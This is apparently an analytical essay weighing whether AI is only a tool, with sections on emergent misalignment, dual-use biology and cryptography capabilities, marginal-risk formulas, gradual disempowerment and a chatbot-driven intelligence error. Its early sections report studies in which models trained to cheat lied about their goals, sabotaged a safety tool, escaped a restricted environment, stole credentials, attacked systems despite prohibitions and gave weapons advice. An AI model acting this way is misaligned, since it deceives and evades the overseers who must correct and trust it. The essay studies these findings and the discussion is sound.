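The most important limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that their tasks rewarded what they think was roughly the right thing. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model's errors would come mainly from pursuing it consistently.

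### Tendencies that nobody chose

Researchers can compare a model's behaviour before and after training to find out whether training can give it tendencies that no developer, application or user chose. That question is separate from whether the model has feelings or a will.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational.

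The educational version is the most revealing because it shows that flawed code alone didn't cause the change. The role-play view plausibly explains this. An assistant that secretly puts security flaws into someone's program is probably not a nice character, so the training makes such characters more likely in general, whereas a teacher who shows students the same flaws could be decent.

The researchers chose the bad code, as a defender can reply, but they didn't choose the hostile answers about other subjects. The problem may also be harder to remove than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave it hidden until something in the context triggers it.

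Reward hacking can have a similar effect without any deliberately bad examples. In November 2025, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model also began to lie about its goals. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Anthropic described this as "solely" an unintended consequence of learning to cheat.

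IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the wider misconduct almost disappeared when the researchers told the model that reward hacking was acceptable. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi argues that a model can learn to do something without becoming the kind of character that does it, if training keeps the two distinct. This would also explain why the educational code did no harm.

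The largest experiment of this kind came in August 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's real training tasks that they knew a model could cheat on. They considered this a plausible stand-in for a normal training run in which nobody had worked hard to prevent cheating.

The resulting model, which they called Hacker-Opus, did much more than cheat on those tasks. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. In one test, the instructions prohibited attacks on those systems, but the model attacked them even after describing them as real. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model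 never made an unauthorised attack.

Hacker-Opus showed no sign of trying to preserve itself. When there was no clear grader and no misconduct would earn a high score, it appeared well behaved. OpenAI calls this kind of behaviour reward-seeking, and compares it to an image classifier that learns to recognise the hospital that took an X-ray instead of the disease it shows. The classifier does this without any wish to identify hospitals, because a tendency that nobody wanted scored well in training.

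So training can give a model severe tendencies that nobody chose. A defender can still reply that Hacker-Opus's developers chose the tasks and rewards, found the problem, and know some ways to reduce it. That is a good reason to hold developers responsible, but it does not help the people who build applications, because Qi and colleagues found it very hard to detect the model's misalignment with ordinary behavioural tests. A company that used such a model to answer letters might see nothing wrong for months, until it gave the model a scored task.

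## 2022 to 2026: Whether capability is dangerous before anyone applies it

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, which describes an experiment with a program for designing medicines. The program proposes molecules and scores them, normally giving higher scores to those that look useful against a disease and lower scores to those that look toxic. For a Swiss conference on how new technology could help people make weapons, the researchers turned the penalty for toxicity into a reward. In under six hours, the program proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold.

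According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of research on cancer drugs, the list included known chemical weapons and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity. Nobody made or tested the new structures, so the review treats the experiment as evidence of how easily people can redirect such a program, not of how toxic any particular structure would be. Anyone who wanted a weapon would still have had to make the substance and find a way to use it.

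The program could already predict toxicity when it was designing medicines, because it couldn't avoid toxic molecules without identifying them. Changing the sign of the score added almost no information. A defender of the tool view can still point out that the program designed medicines until a person made that change, and that it had no preference between the two jobs. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives a similar example of a useful ability that could cause harm, in which a model that helps researchers design antibodies against influenza could equally help someone make a virus more dangerous.

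### Expected harm when motives stay the same

As with the burglar and his route program, a person can be to blame for every harm while the tool still adds to the total. A simple formula helps to work out how much:

expected harm = N × p × D

N is the number of people who try to cause a certain kind of harm in a given year, p is the chance that each one succeeds, and D is the average damage when one does.

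Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 people a year attempt a mass poisoning, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that a successful attack kills 500 people. The expected number of deaths is 200 × 0.0001 × 500 = 10 a year. If a new tool raises the chance of success to 3 in 10,000, the expected number rises to 30, even though the same 200 people have the same motives as before.

An average can hide a lot, since would-be attackers differ in skill. Suppose that two of the 200 are experts, each with a 1 in 100 chance, and that the other 198 have no chance at all. That also comes to 10 deaths a year. What a tool adds then depends on whom it helps:

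| What the tool does | Expected successful attacks a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.02 | 10 |
| Doubles each expert's chance | 0.04 | 20 |
| Gives each novice a 1 in 1,000 chance | 0.218 | 109 |

The last row explains why researchers have mostly studied novices. Novices far outnumber experts, so even a small chance of success for each novice could outweigh a large improvement for the experts. But if novices still can't succeed with AI, the experts are the ones to worry about. Sumnima Singh argues in the magazine AI Frontiers that researchers are failing to evaluate how biologists could misuse AI.

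The three terms are not fully independent. A tool that raises p may also raise N, because more people do something when it becomes easier, as Morrow argued about fast trains and fishing equipment. A defender can reply that the law can lower N by punishing attackers, or lower D by preparing hospitals. Both are good ideas, and neither requires a rule about AI, but reducing the harm that a capability adds doesn't show that it adds none.

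### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, took this argument to its extreme. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, because people can't un-invent a technology. Most balls drawn so far have been white (technologies that help people) or grey (technologies with mixed effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

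In his main thought experiment, nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. Real ones require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only states have been able to produce. If anyone could have made one at home from ordinary materials, cities would not have survived for long. One in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000. With p close to 1 and a city destroyed each time, everyone else's decency would not help much.

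The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they first change how they govern themselves. Bostrom describes a world where the police can't reliably stop small groups, countries can't reliably cooperate, and at least a few people would act destructively. One of his examples is do-it-yourself biology tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions.

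Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown that the urn contains a black ball, and his thought experiment isn't evidence that AI is one. His remedies are also alarming, since very effective policing would require surveillance that a tyrant could use. But the argument does show how large the added harm could become, even though a person sets off every explosion.

### How much does AI help a novice?

Researchers can measure whether present AI raises p. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest laboratory trial so far, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the best language models from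 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

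This result seems to support the tool view only weakly, because so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the other group to finish. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

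Other results slightly favoured the AI group. About 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

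If the chance of a successful attack rose by the same factor, the 10 expected deaths in the invented example would become about 14. The chance could rise by more, because an attack takes several steps. If AI made each of five steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, independently of the others, the whole attack would be about 5.8 times (1.42⁵) as likely to succeed. But the trial shows no sign of this compounding, since the estimate for the three central tasks together was 1.32, slightly less than for one typical task. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and an attacker who fails at either would not benefit from better advice about the other steps.

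Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work that people do at a computer. Their novices answered difficult biology questions and solved long problems, sometimes with up to 13 hours to work. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone. The researchers had results from experts without AI for four of the tests, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

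Only 57 people took part, and they knew whether they were using AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Two other findings suggest the study could understate what is possible. The models on their own often did better than the novices using them, so a more skilful user could have got more out of them. And 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

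One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work needs tacit knowledge, which people gain only through hands-on practice. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. But SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND studied transcripts from the trial and found another cause, which was that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong materials. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports this finding and adds that models from 2026 give better advice.

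This affects how long the reassuring result will last. Novices may be as clumsy in the laboratory in 2027 as they were in 2025, but developers are working hard to remove models' mistakes. Better advice may not help more novices succeed, and only another laboratory trial could show whether it does.

### Thresholds and delayed releases

AI developers already treat some capabilities as dangerous before customers use them. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for extra safeguards whatever customers intend. Zhang and colleagues note that in Anthropic's own trials, Claude Opus 4 gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire biological weapons. That result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put the model under stricter protection. Some laws use the amount of training computation as a rough substitute for such tests.

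In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the label "critical" for capabilities that could create entirely new ways to cause severe harm. It said models with such capabilities would need safeguards even during development, before they had any applications or customers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the critical threshold in cybersecurity. It planned to release Astra broadly, but according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity abilities.

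The US government has done something similar with less publicity. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

The people making these decisions give something up, which suggests that they believe the danger is real. The decisions are weaker evidence of how large the danger is. A company that is about to sell shares may gain from describing its product as dangerously powerful, and a threshold measures only what a model can do, not how many people would misuse it or how much damage they would do.

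### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography offers an unusually clear example of a capability that worried governments before anyone had used it in an attack. Much of the internet's security depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer. When the number is hundreds of digits long, finding its factors is impractical with any published method, though nobody has proved that no quick method exists. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, September 2026) warned that AI might be able to find one.

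By then AI had already found some weaknesses. In July Anthropic announced that its researchers, using Claude Mythos Preview, had greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents, and found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world was replacing its old methods with post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand future quantum computers. AI could test the new methods before everyone depended on them.

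On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind many of the new methods. It described a theoretical attack that would need an enormously powerful quantum computer. Two days later, the NSA and two other US agencies warned that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting cryptography already in use. In their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, the agencies judged that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". But on the same day the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told them to remove several older methods, including some that websites commonly use.

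Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the faster change. Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, told Newsweek he was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the warning was not about the lattice research, although many people had assumed it was. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He would not name them or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. His agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified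 channels. He did not expect that criminals could exploit it, and said that people should not worry about their bank accounts. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and he insisted that the deadlines for the rest, which begin in 2030 with the most important systems, were mandatory.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. Both companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

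They also said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They had also moved up the date for replacing cryptography in their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

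VandeHei adds that the companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He reports that the administration had asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared China might steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had paused. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

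As defenders of the tool view can point out, people directed this research too, since somebody had to set the models to look for weaknesses. Step 2 therefore still holds. But although nobody had stolen a password or read a private message, and no product was on sale, the companies and the government judged that the ability to find such weaknesses was itself a reason to guard the models and speed up the replacement of cryptography. Their judgment is hard to explain if a capability adds no risk until someone misuses it.

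### Would it be safer to stop looking?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposed slowing the research but supported care in how researchers disclose discoveries, especially where people need time to repair systems in use (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that cryptography has become strong because people have spent decades trying to break it in the open, and that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

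Whether she is right depends largely on who would find the weakness next, and when. Suppose that replacing a method takes three years and that a hostile government would discover its weakness on its own in four. If friendly researchers find the weakness today and warn everyone, users finish a year before the government would have found it. If no friendly researchers look, and users start replacing the method only when attacks begin, they are exposed for three years. But if researchers do warn everyone today and the government steals their technique after one year, users are exposed for two years.

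On these figures, research is better than ignorance even if the method leaks. The result changes if the hostile government would never have found the weakness by itself, because then the research creates the only danger. That is less likely given that two companies made the discovery separately, since a third laboratory probably could too.

Goldwasser's argument is harder to apply once people have been warned that a method is weak. Users can start replacing the method as soon as they know this, whereas a thief needs a practical attack. Turning a known weakness into a working attack could therefore help attackers more than defenders, while testing the new standards helps defenders a great deal. Pausing only the first kind of work would lose little of what Goldwasser wants to protect, although researchers may not always be able to tell in advance which kind they are doing.

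### How much does AI add to what people could already do?

The best reply to worries about capability is that people may exaggerate how much danger AI adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which concerns open-weight models. Developers publish the weights of these models, so anyone can download them, run them privately and modify them. Researchers can study the models, and small companies can build on them without depending on a large company, but the developers can't monitor how people use them or take them back.

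Kapoor and colleagues propose assessing the marginal risk of such models in six steps. An analyst should:

1. Identify the threat.
2. Measure the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of how much risk the models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

If a study shows only that a chatbot can explain something dangerous, and a library book explains it equally well, the study completes only the first step. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that, in most cases, the research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the risk is small. The Active Site trial later supplied some of the missing evidence, because its comparison group had internet access.

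Marginal risk also depends on what an analyst compares a model with. Each release may look harmless compared with the previous model. Suppose that each of ten releases raises the chance of a successful attack by 10 per cent. No single release adds much, but together they multiply the chance by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. An analyst could therefore be right that one more release matters little, even if AI as a whole matters a lot.

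The same capability can help defenders. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they feared sophisticated hacking would become cheaper and more accessible. But the letter said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

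Anthropic gave an example in October in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never crashing with a particular kind of error, instead of testing it on examples. It used to be extremely slow. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic and a partner called Theorem had Claude write proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude sometimes had to repair faults in the software first. A separate program can check each proof. An attacker can't exploit a fault that a proof has ruled out, however good his AI is, but he can still look for faults the proof doesn't cover.

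The formula can include defence. If b is the chance that defences stop an attack that would otherwise succeed, then:

expected harm = N × p × (1 − b) × D

Suppose AI doubles p, and defenders use the same AI to raise b from 0.5 to 0.8. The product p × (1 − b) falls from 0.5p to 2p × 0.2 = 0.4p, so expected harm falls by a fifth. But if defenders take a year to install the improvements, b stays at 0.5 and expected harm is doubled for that year. This is why companies give trusted testers early access to strong models, and why the open letter focused so much on time.

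Defence is easier in software than in biology, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can protect millions of people against a new poison or virus that quickly. The same increase in capability might therefore make computers safer after a difficult year or two but make biology more dangerous for much longer. Step 4 can be true of a capability on balance where people can fix weaknesses quickly enough.

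### Can developers leave the dangerous part out?

If a capability adds risk, developers could try to build models that lack it. Most instead train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people can remove those refusals when a model's weights are public. A more thorough method is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents about biological threats from the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. These models had much less knowledge of biological threats than models trained on unfiltered data, but did about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This was far harder with the filtered models than with models that had learned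 the material and then been trained to suppress it.

The method has a large gap, which O'Brien and colleagues point out. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone includes it in the prompt or gives the model a search tool that finds it. The models were also small by 2025 standards, and a larger one might work out some of what the filter removed.

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers often focus on the wrong place to prevent misuse, the model itself. Their example is a model that writes persuasive emails. A company could use it for marketing, and a criminal could use it for phishing, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or money. The text may be the same in both cases. The phishing email is dangerous because of the link the criminal adds and the people he sends it to, and the model has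 no access to either. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can misuse. They think the main defences have to be outside the model, for example in the software that checks incoming email.

This is the most careful version of the tool view's case against regulating the algorithm. It fits the first section's route program exactly, because any change to the weights that stopped the burglar would also stop the delivery firm. It fits the toxic-molecule experiment nearly as well, because a program that had never learned about toxicity would design worse medicines. Similarly, a model that lacked the mathematics to threaten cryptography would probably be poor at mathematics in general.

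But the claim is less convincing where dangerous knowledge has few innocent uses. Most people who want help with biology never need to know how to make a virus more deadly, and the Deep Ignorance models lost little of general value when they lost that knowledge. A model's safety does depend on its surroundings, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but it can also depend on the model itself. In the formula, N and D describe the world around the model, while p depends on both the model and that world. The same person could get more help from one model than from another, so the risk can differ between models even if no one could call a model safe from its weights alone.

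The two approaches also work at different times. Only the developer can filter the training data, and only before training begins. Once the weights are public, nobody can add this safeguard to the copies people have downloaded. Measures outside the model can be added later, but they need something to control, such as a supplier. Companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer requests, whichever model the customer used to design it. Someone who has learned how to break a code needs no supplier, so the only measure left is to replace the code before they use that knowledge.

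## 2019 to 2026: Harm that no user intends

People who use AI to make a poison or break a code intend the harm that follows. By 2019 most writers on AI risk attributed the remaining harms to accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the AI governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that this division was incomplete, because both categories look only at the last step before the harm, and so at the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. With structural harm, changing that last step would leave the risk about the same. They compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

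Their clearest example is a fatal crash in early 2018 involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but the next team would have faced the same pressure.

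People at Uber knowingly turned off a brake, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't excuse the engineers. They argue that lawmakers also have to change the incentives, for example by making companies liable for such crashes. Still, the word "structural" can make such a case sound like nobody's fault. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that to him it suggests "no specific person or organization that was in the wrong".

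Blame is harder to assign in their nuclear example. A country has less reason to strike first in a crisis if it knows that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. AI could help an enemy find those weapons. Suppose, to use invented figures, a country has ten submarines at sea and its enemy has an independent 50 per cent chance of locating each one. The chance of locating all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If AI raises each chance to 95 per cent, the chance of locating all ten becomes 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The country might then strike first for fear of losing its weapons, even if neither side wanted a war and no AI took part in the fighting.

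The tracking program in this example works properly, and the navy that runs it is doing its ordinary job. A defender of the tool view can answer that tracking submarines is a use of AI, which governments could agree to limit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think such agreements are possible and cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent. But such an agreement has to bind both sides at once, and no authority above them exists to enforce it.

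### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their own civilisation without any AI system trying to take it from them. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
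2. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the institutions need their work and cooperation.
3. If AI does the work, institutions need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
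5. The damage spreads. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers, for example, can spend some of the money on persuading governments to allow more of it.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

The second step matters most, and Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook it because they have never lived without it. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it. Without those wages, companies would lose much of their reason to make what people want.

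Governments have depended on people in a similar way, for taxes, soldiers and obedience to the law. Imagine a state that raises £80 billion a year from taxes on wages and £20 billion from taxes on companies. A general strike threatens four-fifths of its revenue. Twenty years later, it raises £10 billion from wages and £190 billion from companies that run on AI. Its revenue has doubled, but a general strike now threatens only a twentieth of it, so the government has less reason to listen to the strikers.

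This harm can occur without any person or machine having bad aims. An accountancy firm that replaces its junior staff and a ministry that automates benefit claims are both acting lawfully, and each may be improving its service. A firm that refuses to automate may lose to faster competitors, for the same reasons Gwern gave for predicting that agents would replace tools.

### Could owners, voters and the law still steer?

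Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could differ from earlier machines, which also replaced workers but left most people better off. They say those machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the more complicated ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, for example, but someone still had to know which sum to do, and AI could eventually do both. The argument depends on that forecast, and it fails if large areas of work remain that only people can do well.

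People might also live on shares or a state income instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people comfortable, but they call it relative disempowerment, in which people remain wealthy but make a shrinking share of the decisions. They warn that a booming economy could hide the change. Owners could in theory insist on making the decisions themselves, but they would then face the same kind of competition as the accountancy firm.

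Voting is a better objection, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Pensioners do little paid work, yet few democratic governments dare to ignore them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners, and the state still needs those workers. Nobody knows how well elections would protect people if the state needed hardly anyone's labour, and Kulveit and colleagues can't show that elections would fail.

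People could also notice what was happening and pass laws to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressures reinforce each other, since the companies that gain from replacing people will also use their money to shape public opinion and policy. That makes resistance difficult but not impossible, and is a reason to pass laws early, while governments still depend on their citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the account's assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could well cause a financial crash or a revolt that stops investment in AI for years.

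These objections make the outcome less likely than a quick reading of the six steps suggests, but they don't restore step 4 of the tool view, because they concern how well people would respond to a danger that AI had added.

The argument gives only limited support to people who want to regulate models. Kulveit and colleagues say the outcome could still occur even if each AI system did what its designers intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise concludes that much of the work would have to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their needs. A defender of step 5 can fairly say that inspecting a model's weights would reveal none of this.

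### Relying on a machine that is usually right

A much more common problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence or a quick check would show it is wrong. For example, a driver might follow the satnav past a "road closed" sign. People who are neither malicious nor stupid can make this mistake, because it makes sense to check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one.

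But people can cut back their checking faster than the machine improves. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a month from an AI system that gets 100 of them wrong. The staff check 90 per cent of the reports and catch every error in those, so 10 errors get through. A new version gets only 20 wrong. The staff come to trust it and check only 20 per cent, so 16 errors get through, more than before, even though the machine makes a fifth as many. If the staff had kept checking 90 per cent, only 2 would have got through.

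The figures are invented, and in many offices the gain in accuracy would outweigh the loss of attention. The danger is greatest where a single error can be disastrous. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information behind their decisions about nuclear weapons. Even a president with sole control of the launch order could give it because of a mistaken warning. The paper recommends that governments examine conventional sensors and intelligence systems as well as the nuclear command system.

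### The Chinese ship

Something like this nearly happened in the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, for CNN) describes an intelligence report that circulated through the American military, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. According to CNN's sources, armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report.

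Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting.

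One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN relied on four unnamed people, could not establish what the ship was carrying, and got no comment from the Pentagon. The military was planning to board the ship, not sink it, so war was only a possibility, but boarding a Chinese ship by force because of an invented cargo would still have been serious.

Nothing in CNN's account suggests that the chatbot had aims of its own. People asked the question, circulated the answer, ordered the operation and called it off. CNN concluded that the immediate danger was people making momentous decisions based on false information, rather than AI escaping control. The incident supports steps 1 and 2 of the tool view but counts heavily against step 4, because the false report came from a chatbot that was only answering a question.

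A rule requiring people to check any AI-assisted claim against its sources before using force could have helped, without any change to the algorithm. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the Pentagon's principles already require people to exercise appropriate judgment over military AI, but that the armed forces and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output. Three senators later demanded investigations into reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

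### Governing a society or completing a task

The analyst handed over a judgment without announcing it. In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued about whether people should ever do this deliberately. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some of Anthropic's employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

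Supporters of handing decisions over to AI compare those decisions to driving. They argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. The argument is good for cars because nearly everyone agrees that fewer road deaths are better. It doesn't extend easily to dividing up a country's income, because people disagree about what a better result would be and statistics can't settle that disagreement.

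Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported human control. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished letting AI govern a society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

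Amodei's distinction is less clear for a program that decides benefit claims than for a taxi or a parliament. Deciding one claim is a task, but a program that decides every claim in the country and revises its own guidelines does part of a government's work. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a society could give up control to AI by automating one task after another, without ever voting to do so. Amodei accepts some limits on automation, including slowing it where it threatens severe job disruption and keeping people in charge of AI that builds more AI.

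He also complained that rival executives repeat the slogan "AI should be just a tool" while making the same kinds of products as everyone else. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, notes that this was his most significant public statement since Anthropic sold shares to the public the week before, so he had commercial reasons to make it. The complaint is still fair, because a company that wants AI to remain a tool has to build and sell it as one.

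### If every harm is a human choice

A defender of the tool view can say that all of these cases result from human choices. Engineers turned off the brake, an analyst trusted a chatbot, and companies and voters will decide how much to automate. People gave the same answer after an American missile killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school. Critics suspected AI was to blame, but former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign blamed people, as Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

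The answer preserves step 3, but only by counting buying a system, trusting it, failing to check it and keeping up with a competitor as human uses of it. No harm could then count as evidence against step 3, because some person will always have done one of these things. Step 5, which says the law should govern uses, would also give lawmakers little guidance about which uses to restrict, because "use" would cover whatever people did before the harm.

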